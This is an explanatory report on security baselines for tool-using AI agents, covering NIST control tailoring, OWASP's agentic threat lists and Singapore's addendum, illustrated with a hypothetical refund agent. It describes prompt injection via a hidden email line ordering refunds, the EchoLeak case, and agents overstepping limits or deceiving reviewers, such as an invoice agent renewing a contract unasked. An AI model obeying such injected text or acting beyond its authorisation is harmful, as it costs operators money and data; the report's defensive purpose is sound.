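# Baseline safeguards for AI agents that use tools: how they are derived from threat catalogues and how omissions are justified

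## What agents with tools are, and what a security baseline is

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over several steps. A tool is a function or service that the model can call, such as a search engine, a database, a payment interface or a code runner. Because agents can send email, change records and spend money, organisations that use them want a security baseline, which is a minimum set of protective measures that every agent of a given kind must have before it goes into service. Several bodies have published baselines since 2025. Most start from a list of the ways agents fail or are compromised by attackers, and attach measures to each entry. They differ in what they list and in what an organisation must do when it skips a measure.

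### The agent loop

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets security standards for federal agencies, gives a more formal definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It says an agent consists of at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. The request covers only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which excludes ordinary chatbots.

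In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes the loop that runs the company's coding agent. The software around the model, usually called the harness, assembles a prompt, which is one long text containing standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. The model then produces text that is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

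The model produces a text request for an action, and ordinary software performs it, so the model never accesses a database or a bank account directly. A program or a person can refuse the request before the software acts on it. The prompt keeps growing and mixes the operator's instructions with whatever the tools have returned.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project.

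### An example: the refund agent

An online shop might use an agent to handle customer complaints. This refund agent has four tools, which let it read customer emails, look up orders in a database, issue refunds of up to $200 and send replies. It cannot delegate to other agents or run code.

In an ordinary case, a customer emails that a $35 lamp arrived broken. The harness puts the email into the prompt, and the model calls a tool to retrieve the customer's order from the database. It then calls the payment service to refund the $35. Once the service confirms the refund, the model drafts a reply and the harness sends it, without anyone at the shop having looked at any of these steps.

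### Why tools raise the stakes

Granados writes that when a model has no tools, it suggests steps and the user carries them out. This is slow, but the user can catch mistakes before they take effect. A refund agent with tools that misreads an email can pay out the money without that check. *Introducing the ARC Framework*, from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, describes the change as a shift from "bad text output" to real-world actions. It cites a coding agent that reportedly deleted a developer's entire drive while clearing a cache.

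An agent can take a harmful action without breaking any rule that the software enforces. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices and finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new contract and ask someone. Conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. The agent may infer that renewing helps it process the invoices, and try to pay. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, every component permits the payment, even though nobody authorised the company to sign a new contract.

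Reading data can also do damage, because a disclosure is hard to take back. OpenAI's guide uses the term "blast radius" for the harm an agent could still do with its security measures in force. The refund agent's blast radius is larger than the $200 limit suggests, because that limit applies to each refund separately. Fifty refunds at the limit come to $10,000, and the order database holds other people's names and addresses.

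### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an agent treats text it reads, such as a web page or an email, as an instruction. Suppose an email to the shop ends with a line in white letters on a white background, telling the agent to refund the sender's last ten orders. A person reading the email would not see that line, but the harness passes the whole text to the model, including the hidden line, and a vulnerable model may request the ten refunds.

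In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL, a language for querying databases, into a web form, and a badly written program runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whether that text came from the operator or from a stranger.

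Developers can label the parts of a prompt. Codex, for example, gives each item a role, and the roles have an order of priority, with system messages at the top. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that labels, delimiters and written warnings are worth having but are not a hard security boundary. They depend on the model respecting them every time, even when attackers are trying to make it fail.

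*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that turn all text into one shared kind of numerical representation and have no enforced barrier between control and data. The argument has three parts. Once text is in the shared form, the model cannot reliably recover where a passage came from. A passage from a stranger still enters the computation that determines what the model does next. Training covers a finite number of examples, but a malicious request can be phrased in infinitely many ways, so training cannot guarantee that the model will treat them all alike.

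This result rules out only perfect prevention, so attacks could still be made rare. It would not apply to an architecture that really separates instructions from data, which researchers are trying to design. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt what an agent passes to its tools even when the agent obeys no outside instruction. For example, a customer who quotes somebody else's order number or lies about a broken lamp may get a refund without injecting any command.

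David C advises designers to treat the model as a deputy that anyone can confuse, and to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. For the shop, that means assuming that anyone who knows its email address might search its orders, issue refunds and write to customers in its name. Designers should then put most of their effort into safeguards that do not depend on a language model and that constrain what the system can do. If the remaining risk is intolerable, David C adds, the job may not suit a language model.

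### Controls and threat catalogues

A control is a technical or organisational measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. A filter that flags suspicious emails makes a successful injection less likely. A daily limit on refunds reduces the loss from an injection without making one less likely. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, also mostly limits the damage. If the database tool returns only the orders of the customer who wrote the email, a hijacked agent has little else to leak.

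A control's effectiveness depends heavily on where it sits. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools and the environment in which it runs, and warns that an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a weakness in any of the other three. OpenAI's guide recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, an injected email could lead the model to ignore the $200 cap if it is only written in the prompt, whereas a check in the payment service applies regardless of what the model produces. A control can also cover less than it appears to. Codex has a sandbox that restricts file and network access, but Bolin notes that it covers only the agent's built-in command-line tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

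Security specialists use a threat catalogue to work out what might go wrong with an agent and which controls it therefore needs. A threat catalogue is a structured, numbered list of ways a kind of system can fail or come under attack. OpenAI's guide contains a short, unnumbered version with eight classes, each with a description of what can happen and a condition to test. For prompt injection, the description is that the agent changes records or sends out information, and the condition is that untrusted content cannot authorise sensitive actions. Other classes include compromised suppliers, poisoned memory, runaway execution and tampering with the audit trail.

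A baseline derived from a threat catalogue will probably omit whatever the catalogue omits. NIST's request for information distinguishes attacks through hostile data, backdoors planted in a model, and models that pursue the wrong objective although nobody has tampered with them. A list of only attackers' techniques would miss the third kind, of which the invoice agent with its subscription is a mild case. A catalogue will also contain many entries that do not apply to a particular agent. Threats that arise between cooperating agents, or from running code, do not apply to the refund agent, so its owner can reasonably skip the controls that address only those threats.

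### Why have a baseline at all

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* defines control baselines as "predefined sets of controls" put together for the protection needs of a group or community. An organisation starts with a baseline and tailors it to a particular system by removing, replacing or adding controls and documenting the changes. NIST also recognises an approach in which the organisation selects its own controls without a predefined set.

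Selecting safeguards from scratch for each agent is hard when there are many agents and they change quickly. GovTech Singapore says that an in-depth assessment of every deployment, configuration change and new capability "does not scale". If the shop gives its refund agent a fifth tool, say for issuing vouchers, the old assessment is out of date. With a baseline, the shop does the common part once and can concentrate on what the vouchers change. For one important system, selecting safeguards from scratch may well be better.

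The common part need not be new, either. Respondents to NIST's request for information on agent security widely agreed that agents bring novel threats and that established cybersecurity principles still apply once adapted (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*).

A baseline cannot fit every agent equally well. NIST concedes that no single set of controls deals with every concern in every situation. A set that is too weak for an agent with access to a payroll system will be too restrictive for one that books meeting rooms. Excessive controls can also reduce security, as OpenAI's guide warns that controls which get in the way of legitimate work can push people towards less governed alternatives. A workable baseline therefore needs a way to leave controls out, and the vocabulary for doing so predates AI agents.

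A compensating control is a different measure that an organisation uses in place of a required one. NIST's glossary entry on *compensating controls* requires them to provide "equivalent or comparable protection". If a baseline requires human approval of every payment, the shop might instead propose a daily ceiling of $1,000 on refunds and a review of the full list each evening. Whether that is comparable is a matter of judgement, because the ceiling limits the loss from a bad refund, but approval would have stopped the refund before it went out.

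Residual risk is what remains after the chosen controls are in place, in line with NIST's definition of *residual risk*. For agents it will often be large. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), who present Singapore's framework in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, expect significant residual risk even after an organisation has put several controls in place, because the field is moving so fast. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to live with the remaining risk, made by a person with the authority to do so. For example, the shop's head of finance might sign a note accepting a possible loss of $1,000 a day. If the developer just never considered the total possible loss, the risk has not been accepted, even though the exposure is the same.

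Three questions bring out the differences between one published baseline and another:

1. What list of threats does it start from? The list may cover attackers only, or honest malfunction too, and it may rest on real incidents or on what a committee could imagine.
2. How does it get from threats to controls? Some authors publish a table that ties each control to the threats it addresses, so that the owner of the refund agent can see which controls lose their purpose when an agent runs no code. Without such a table, the owner has to guess why a control is there.
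3. What must someone do who omits a control? The answer can be nothing at all. It can be a written reason, under the rule known as comply or explain, by which an organisation either adopts a control or justifies its absence in writing. It can also be a compensating control, or a signature from someone senior enough to answer for the loss. For some controls, the authors may allow no omission.

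## NIST's control baselines and the planned versions for AI agents

The practice of starting from a predefined set of controls is much older than AI agents. NIST has maintained a catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, since 2005. The current revision is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). A companion document, SP 800-53B, sorts some of those controls into baselines. US federal agencies must implement a minimum set from the catalogue. Both documents are optional for anyone else, such as an online shop with a refund agent, though NIST invites them to use the baselines. NIST plans to build its guidance for AI agents on these documents.

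### A catalogue and three baselines

NIST divides the catalogue into 20 families, such as access control (AC) and system and information integrity (SI). Each control has a code, such as AC-6 for least privilege. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which strengthens a base control. For example, AC-6(5) limits who may hold privileged accounts. SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-53 Controls*, a vendor's guide, counts 1,196 entries, including enhancements.

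NIST lists the dangers its controls address as hostile attacks, human errors, natural disasters, structural failures, foreign intelligence services and privacy risks. These are broad headings, not a numbered threat catalogue, and the tables in SP 800-53B mark only which baselines include each control. Readers therefore have to work out from a control's text which threat it addresses.

An organisation picks its baseline according to how much harm a failure could do. It rates the system low, moderate or high on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the highest of the three ratings sets the system's overall level. NIST calls this the high water mark and justifies it on the grounds that a compromise of one objective usually affects the others. The shop might rate its refund agent moderate on confidentiality, since the order database holds names and addresses, and moderate on integrity,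 since the agent moves money. Availability could be low, because staff can answer customers by hand for a day. The agent would then be a moderate-impact system.

The low baseline contains 149 controls and enhancements, the moderate baseline 287 and the high baseline 370, according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*. Well under half of the catalogue is therefore in any security baseline. A privacy baseline also applies at every impact level.

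The choice of level makes a large difference for an agent because least privilege and separation of duties (AC-5) are in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. Dual authorization, AC-3(2), requires two people to approve an action and is in none of the baselines. An organisation could therefore apply the full high baseline to an agent that pays out money, let one person approve even the largest payments, and not have to justify the missing second approval.

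NIST states the assumptions behind its baselines, some of which do not hold for AI agents. The baselines assume general-purpose, networked systems with several users, some of whom are not allowed to see each other's information. They also assume that information persists for days or weeks, and that the organisation has the staff and money to implement the controls, though NIST concedes that small businesses may not.

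NIST also lists conditions that the baselines do not address, and says that an organisation probably needs additional controls if any of them holds. One is insider threats. NIST presumably had employees in mind, but an agent hijacked by prompt injection is much like a dishonest employee, because it uses a valid account and permitted tools on someone else's behalf. If that comparison is right, the unmodified baseline is too weak for almost any agent that reads text from untrusted sources.

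### How tailoring works

Once an organisation has chosen a baseline, it tailors it. NIST lists six activities and permits others.

The organisation first identifies common controls, which one part of the organisation provides and many systems inherit. If the shop already has a central log store, the agent's owner can send the agent's logs there instead of building another. The owner still has to check that an inherited control protects this system well enough. For example, a login system bought for the shop's staff may not be able to give software its own account.

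The next step, scoping, removes controls that do not apply to the system. For example, controls on wireless networks apply only if the system uses wireless. An organisation may also drop a control that would interfere with its mission or that depends on an assumption that does not hold. Another scoping rule allows exceptions to the high water mark. Because the refund agent's availability rating is low, the shop could omit controls that support only availability and are not in the low baseline, such as an alternate processing site (CP-7). The shop must support the omission with a risk assessment and must not weaken the protection of security-relevant information. Controls that implement a legal requirement must stay wherever the law applies.

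An organisation that still needs a control but cannot implement it can select a compensating control. NIST accepts technical infeasibility, excessive cost and harm to the business as reasons. The organisation must look for a substitute in the SP 800-53 catalogue before looking elsewhere, explain why it could not implement the original control and how the substitute meets the requirement, and then assess and accept the risk of the substitution. NIST adds that compensating controls are not a way of avoiding requirements.

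Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, leaves open how often to scan. The chosen value becomes part of the control, so an organisation that writes "weekly" but scans quarterly fails RA-5. The remaining two activities are adding controls that the baseline lacks, where a risk assessment shows a need, and writing down enough technical detail for somebody to implement each control without changing its intent.

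The organisation records all of this in the system security plan, where it has to account for every control in the selected baseline. If it removes a control, it records the rationale, which the responsible officials approve along with the plan. NIST says that organisations "do not arbitrarily remove" controls, and expects a defensible reason based on business needs and an explicit judgement of risk. In management standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the equivalent record is a separate document, the Statement of Applicability.

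NIST's rule therefore requires organisations to implement each control in the baseline or give a signed explanation for leaving it out. They don't have to explain leaving out controls that aren't in the baseline, which gives the people who draw it up a lot of power. For example, the baseline doesn't include dual authorization, so thousands of organisations can omit it without giving a written reason.

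The rule also allows reasons that have little to do with threats, such as cost, schedule and performance, so a plan can be complete and properly signed and still leave an agent exposed. NIST offers a partial remedy by grouping controls that serve one purpose into "capabilities". Assessors have traditionally passed or failed controls one by one. With a capability, they can consider whether a missing control matters, given the others in the group. A shop could define "no large loss through refunds" as a capability and judge each omission against it.

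### Three controls tailored to the refund agent

The moderate baseline includes AC-6 (least privilege), and the shop has no reason to drop it, but it needs to specify what the control means for this agent. The agent could have its own account, not shared with any other program. The order tool could return only orders that belong to the sender's address, once that address has been verified, because anyone can forge the "from" line of an email. The payment tool could send money only to the card that paid for the order. With these limits, an attacker who hijacks the agent could still trigger refunds that nobody is owed, but could not browse other customers' orders or send money to a new account.

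NIST shares this reading. In an outline of its planned AI guidance, NIST (2026) says that least privilege applies to AI agents and other non-human identities as well as to people, and suggests giving each automated service its own unshared identity.

AC-5, separation of duties, is harder to meet. The refund agent both decides that a customer deserves a refund and pays it, which AC-5 is meant to prevent. Full compliance would require somebody else to approve each payment, but the shop wants to pay small refunds immediately. NIST says a small organisation may use more frequent auditing, targeted training or stronger personnel screening in place of AC-5. Training and screening staff would do little to control a language model, so auditing is the remaining option. The shop could propose the daily ceiling of $1,000 and the evening review of all refunds in place of AC-5.

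An assessor may still doubt that this is comparable protection, and the shop's case depends on the ceiling. The shop can strengthen its case by adding AC-3(2) for refunds above, say, $100. Strictly, AC-3(2) requires two people, so approval of the agent's request by a single employee would be weaker, and the plan should describe it as weaker.

SI-10, input validation, requires the system to check that specified inputs are valid. The shop can apply it fully to the model's tool-call requests, because ordinary software can check that the order number exists, that the order belongs to this customer and that the refund does not exceed the price. SI-10 does very little for the incoming email, because a complaint has no fixed format and no validity check can reliably separate a description of a broken lamp from an instruction to the model. The shop should state in its plan that SI-10 covers tool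 calls but not the text of emails, and rely on AC-6 and the ceiling to limit the damage.

An enhancement, SI-10(5), restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. That would suit an agent that processes invoices from ten known suppliers. But the refund agent has to read email from any customer, so the shop can leave out SI-10(5) on the ground that it would stop the agent from doing its job.

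### Two baselines with a closer link to threats

The shop had to supply the threats itself in all three examples. Two other long-standing baselines do more of that work in advance.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes IT-Grundschutz, a method built from modules for particular systems and processes. The 2023 edition of its compendium starts from 47 numbered "elementary threats", which include fire, the misuse of permissions and incorrect use by honest staff. Each module contains basic requirements, standard requirements and additional requirements for systems with high protection needs. Each module also has a cross-reference table that shows which elementary threats each requirement counters.

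With such a table, the owner of a system can see what an omission would expose. If a requirement is marked against only two threats and neither can arise, the reason for omitting it is easy to write and check. If it is the only requirement marked against a serious threat, the owner knows that a substitute is necessary. The table also spares most organisations their own risk analysis, because the office has already done one for ordinary systems with normal protection needs. The 2023 edition has no module for AI agents, however, and where no module fits, the method requires organisations to do their own analysis using the list of 47 threats.

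The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, tries to measure the link between controls and threats. It publishes 153 safeguards, including a basic set of 56 for every organisation. Version 2.0 of its Community Defense Model (2021) compares them with ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that the research organisation MITRE compiles from observed attacks. CIS used industry reports to choose five major types of attack: malware, ransomware, web application hacking, misuse by insiders, and targeted intrusions. It listed the ATT&CK techniques used in each type, mapped its safeguards to them, and counted the techniques that had at least one safeguard against them. The basic 56 safeguards covered 77% of the techniques across the five types, and all 153 covered 91%.

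These figures are a good argument for a small baseline, since the last 97 safeguards add only 14 percentage points. But they don't show how well the safeguards work, because a technique counts as covered if a relevant safeguard exists, however rarely it stops the attack. Rare and common techniques also count equally. The 2021 exercise predates agents with tools, so the 77% doesn't apply to prompt injection. Someone could repeat the calculation with a catalogue of attacks on agents, but the result would be only as good as that catalogue.

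### From baselines to overlays

NIST adapts its baselines to new technologies through overlays. Its announcement of the AI project, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, defines overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls, enhancements and supplemental guidance produced by applying the tailoring rules to a baseline. In effect, experts tailor the baseline once for a whole class of systems, and each organisation then makes smaller adjustments. An overlay can select controls from the catalogue, change their wording, fill in their blanks and add advice. NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* is a draft overlay for supercomputers.

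NIST released a concept paper for its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) on 14 August 2025. People at its earlier workshops had asked for something more practical than a general framework. Katerina Megas, who manages a cybersecurity programme at NIST, told the trade publication MeriTalk that they wanted implementation guidance "looking at security controls". The paper proposed five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and controls for AI developers.

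NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a single-agent system as one that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. In a multi-agent system, several agents coordinate their actions. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Special Publication for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, the concept paper's example of a single agent is an enterprise copilot that might create calendar entries. The refund agent would also be a single-agent system, although a mistaken refund does more harm than a mistaken calendar entry.

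The overlays will be voluntary. In its answers to common questions, NIST says that organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them. MeriTalk reports that NIST does not intend the overlays as full security frameworks and assumes that basic safeguards, such as access control and incident response, are already in place.

### What the outline for predictive AI shows

The most detailed evidence of what an agent overlay might look like is the outline that NIST published in January 2026 for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. It uses two examples, one predicting when machinery will need maintenance and the other screening job applicants' résumés. NIST describes three steps for developing an overlay:

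1. Map the attacks and mitigations in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI to controls in SP 800-53.
2. Identify the controls that an organisation should already have because they are in the moderate baseline.
3. Tailor the controls to the use case.

Each entry in the outline records whether the control is in the moderate baseline, which stages of the system's life it applies to, how to adapt it, and the codes of the attacks it addresses. These codes link controls to attacks, which SP 800-53B does not do. If NIST includes them for agents, the shop will be able to use them to justify omitting controls, much as IT-Grundschutz users can with the cross-reference tables.

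Six of the eleven entries that NIST has worked out are not in the moderate baseline, which suggests how far the ordinary baseline falls short. The six include threat modelling during development (SA-11(2)) and preventing data exfiltration (SC-7(10)). NIST lists 48 more candidates, some of which seem to have little to do with AI, such as automatic voltage controls for power equipment. It says the list is unfinished, so the proportions may change.

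In the second step, NIST assumes that whoever uses the overlay has already implemented the moderate baseline. This is reasonable for a federal agency with a moderate-impact system, but a small organisation unfamiliar with SP 800-53 would have the overlay's few AI controls without the 287 baseline controls they are meant to supplement. NIST seems aware of the problem, since it asked reviewers for other ways to identify the controls an organisation can be assumed to have.

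Some of the advice will not carry over to agents. For SI-3(8), which covers detecting unauthorised commands, NIST recommends parsing incoming data to make sure it contains no system-level commands, much as programs detect SQL injection. This may work for sensor readings, but David C's objection applies to an agent that reads email. A language model has no separate channel for commands, so a parser has nothing definite to look for. An agent overlay that copied this entry unchanged would give its users a control that seems appropriate but fails against the main attack.

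### Has an agent overlay appeared?

As of 2 December 2026, NIST had not published an overlay for AI agents. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the concept paper and the outline for predictive AI. NIST had renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October, following an executive order of 29 September that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Only the terminology changed, and the five use cases remain.

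The work is running late. NIST originally hoped to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target for the general and predictive volumes to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June 2026, but neither is on the project page. The volume on agents, NISTIR 8605D, is planned last. NIST expects to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources.

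The list of attacks behind the overlays is changing too. The January outline uses the 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. The delay may be useful, because NIST, which has also run its own tests of agent hijacking, could hardly write a good agent overlay without such an index. Comments on the draft close on 18 December, so the agent volume is unlikely to have a settled list of attacks to start from before 2027.

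## OWASP's list of agent threats and the Singapore control table mapped to it

Organisations that can't wait for NIST's agent overlay can use a list of agent threats from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has tagged a set of controls with the numbers on that list, so an agent's owner can look up which threats each control is meant to address. IT-Grundschutz lets owners of ordinary systems do the same.

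### The fifteen threats

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) comes from its Agentic Security Initiative, which John Sotiropoulos and Ron Del Rosario lead. OWASP released the first version in February 2025 and version 1.1 in December. The group drew a reference architecture of an agent, with its model, tools, memory and supporting services, and used it to identify threats. It kept only those that are new or take a different form in agents, because other OWASP guides cover the rest.

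The original list has fifteen entries:

| No. | Threat | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Memory poisoning | An attacker plants false information in the agent's memory |
| T2 | Tool misuse | An attacker gets the agent to use permitted tools harmfully |
| T3 | Privilege compromise | The agent obtains or lends out more access than it should |
| T4 | Resource overload | An attacker exhausts computing power or paid services |
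| T5 | Cascading hallucination attacks | A false statement by the model spreads into later decisions |
| T6 | Intent breaking and goal manipulation | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do |
| T7 | Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | The agent pursues its task by harmful or deceptive means |
| T8 | Repudiation and untraceability | Nobody can establish what the agent did or why |
| T9 | Identity spoofing and impersonation | An attacker poses as a user or an agent |
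| T10 | Overwhelming human in the loop | Reviewers get more requests than they can check |
| T11 | Unexpected remote code execution and code attacks | An attacker gets the agent to write or run harmful code |
| T12 | Agent communication poisoning | An attacker corrupts messages between agents |
| T13 | Rogue agents in multi-agent systems | A compromised agent operates inside a group |
| T14 | Human attacks on multi-agent systems | A person exploits the trust between agents |
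| T15 | Human manipulation | The agent misleads a user who trusts it |

The numbering has since grown. HUMAN Security's *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), a vendor's commentary, counts seventeen threats.

Privilege compromise (T3) includes the "confused deputy", an agent that has more access than the person instructing it and uses that access on the person's behalf. OWASP gives the example of an agent that can query a database but doesn't check who is asking, so a stranger can use it to run queries the database would otherwise refuse. An agent can also get around restrictions by chaining tools. The refund agent's order lookup and email tool may each work within their limits, but if the agent looks up one customer's address and puts it in a reply to another, the shop has leaked personal data.

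A cascading hallucination (T5) can begin with an ordinary mistake. Suppose the refund agent wrongly tells a customer that the shop takes back worn shoes, and the shop saves the reply in the customer's history. If the agent reads the history a month later, it may treat the mistake as policy and refund a worn pair. An attacker who notices this can provoke such mistakes.

Misaligned behaviour (T7), such as the invoice agent's attempt to renew a subscription, does not need an attacker either, although most entries on OWASP's list involve one.

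T10 and T15 both concern the people who supervise the agent. T10 covers overloading them. For example, someone who wants to hide a fraudulent refund could send 400 small complaints on the same day, so that the employee doing the evening review skims the list. T15 covers the agent misleading them, for example by telling the employee that a photograph confirms damage it doesn't show. A second reviewer would help with the 400 complaints but do little about the false assurance.

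Prompt injection is the first entry in OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models. In the agent list it has no number, but it is a way to cause several of the numbered threats. The hidden line in the email to the shop changes the agent's goal (T6), and the agent then misuses the refund tool (T2). This one attack falls under two entries, so the number of threats a control addresses is a poor measure of how many separate dangers it removes.

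The refund agent runs no code and works alone, so the shop can rule out T11 to T14. If the agent keeps no memory between emails, the shop can mostly rule out T1 too. It can write down these reasons in a few lines.

The shop would be wrong to treat the remaining threats as a complete list. OWASP left out supply-chain attacks and the poisoning of document collections that a model searches for answers, because it considers them covered by its list for language models. It tells readers to include application, interface and model threats in their own analysis. If the shop built its baseline from T1 to T15 alone, it would have no reason to include a check on where the agent's tools came from.

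### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

In December 2025 OWASP published a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. HUMAN Security describes the new list's role as "narrower" and "more operational" than that of the original, which is meant to map everything that could go wrong.

| No. | Risk | Closest entries in the longer list |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | T6 |
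| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | T2 |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | T3, T9 |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | None in the original fifteen |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | T11 |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | T1 |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | T12 |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | T5 |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | T15 |
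| ASI10 | Rogue agents | T7, T13 |

The right-hand column is approximate because OWASP redrew the boundaries between some threat categories. Cascading failures, for instance, can start from any fault that spreads between agents, including a hallucination. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of a detection agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack. Other agents accept the alert and shut systems down, causing an outage even though there was no attack.

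The Top 10 also adds an entry for supply-chain attacks, covering poisoned tools and connections that an agent loads while running, and includes poisoned document collections in ASI06. Resource overload, untraceable actions and overwhelmed reviewers no longer have their own entries. Without an entry for untraceable actions, an organisation that switched from the longer list to the Top 10 could easily lose its reason for keeping good logs.

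OWASP chose the ten by drawing on incidents and expert opinion. Sotiropoulos calls the process an "evidence-driven refresh" and names NIST, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Airbus and JPMorgan among those consulted. OWASP (2025) reports contributions from more than 100 people and a review board that included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Neither describes a scoring formula. OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications relies mostly on test data showing how many applications have each weakness, but nobody has comparable data for agents. The order of the ten is therefore best read as informed judgement rather than measurement.

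The evidence is also thinner for some entries than for others. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, where they write that the risks are "not theoretical". They name a case for six of the ten risks, but none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09. One case is EchoLeak, in which a hidden prompt in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out private data. Several of the cases were demonstrations by security researchers, which prove that an attack is possible but not that it is common. Thin evidence matters less for a threat catalogue than it would for a ranking, since a serious threat should be listed even if it has not yet caused harm.

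OWASP recommends mitigations along with both lists, but they are advice, and an organisation that ignores one owes nobody an explanation.

### ATLAS and MAESTRO

MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK, the catalogue CIS used to measure its safeguards. It groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, from reconnaissance to theft or damage, and includes case studies from real attacks and researchers' exercises. This helps a defender see where to interrupt an attack. ATLAS has no category for an agent that goes wrong by itself, so a baseline derived only from it would probably miss the invoice agent.

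MAESTRO, which the security researcher Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, is a method for listing the threats to an agent system. It divides the system into seven layers, including the foundation model, the data, the agent framework and the surrounding ecosystem of other agents. The analyst looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross layers. OWASP calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE, an older method for conventional software, but chose not to follow it. It thought a formal methodology would put off newcomers, and MAESTRO also covers traditional software and machine-learning threats that OWASP wanted to leave to its other guides.

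An analyst using MAESTRO is more likely to find a threat specific to one system, because the analysis starts from that system's parts. But two analysts may produce different lists, and their employers then can't easily compare controls. OWASP's threats have fixed numbers, so another body, such as a government agency, can map controls to them once for everyone.

### Singapore's addendum

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) is an addendum to the agency's 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems and the accompanying practical guide. The agency consulted the public from 22 October to 31 December 2025 and published the addendum on 17 June 2026. Its website still has the words "for public consultation" under the June date, but a law firm's note, Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), confirms that the text is final.

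The addendum is voluntary, and its controls may not suit every organisation. It covers cybersecurity and does not specifically address AI safety, fairness or transparency, or the use of AI to commit cyberattacks and scams. According to Baker McKenzie, its two main concerns are "rogue actions", in which an agent carries out unintended or harmful tasks, and the disclosure of sensitive data.

The 2024 guidelines already told organisations to start with a risk assessment. For agents, the addendum adds four steps.

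The owner assesses the agent's autonomy, meaning how freely it chooses its actions. OWASP describes a range from agents whose sequence of steps is fixed in code, with the model only filling in details, to agents where the model decides everything from the conversation. More autonomy makes the owner's later steps harder, because the owner can't predict which tool will receive another tool's output.

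To model the threats, the owner maps the agent's workflow and looks for places where an attacker could interfere. One technique is taint tracing, which means following untrusted data through the workflow. Programmers have long used it on conventional software. They mark data from an outside source, and whatever the program computes from it, as tainted. Then they look for any route by which tainted data reaches a sensitive operation without passing an adequate check.

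Taint spreads further in an agent because once the model has read a stranger's email, everything it then writes may reflect that email, including a harmless-looking summary or a refund request. Asking a model whether the text is safe does not remove the taint, since the email can influence that answer too. A narrow check by ordinary software can remove it for one purpose. For example, if the payment service confirms from its own records that an order exists, belongs to the sender and cost $35, the price given in the email no longer matters much.

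The addendum calls for identifying the risks of each capability, meaning each thing the agent can do, such as running code or sending messages. Two agents built on the same model can have very different risks because their capabilities can differ. The addendum takes its classification from GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework.

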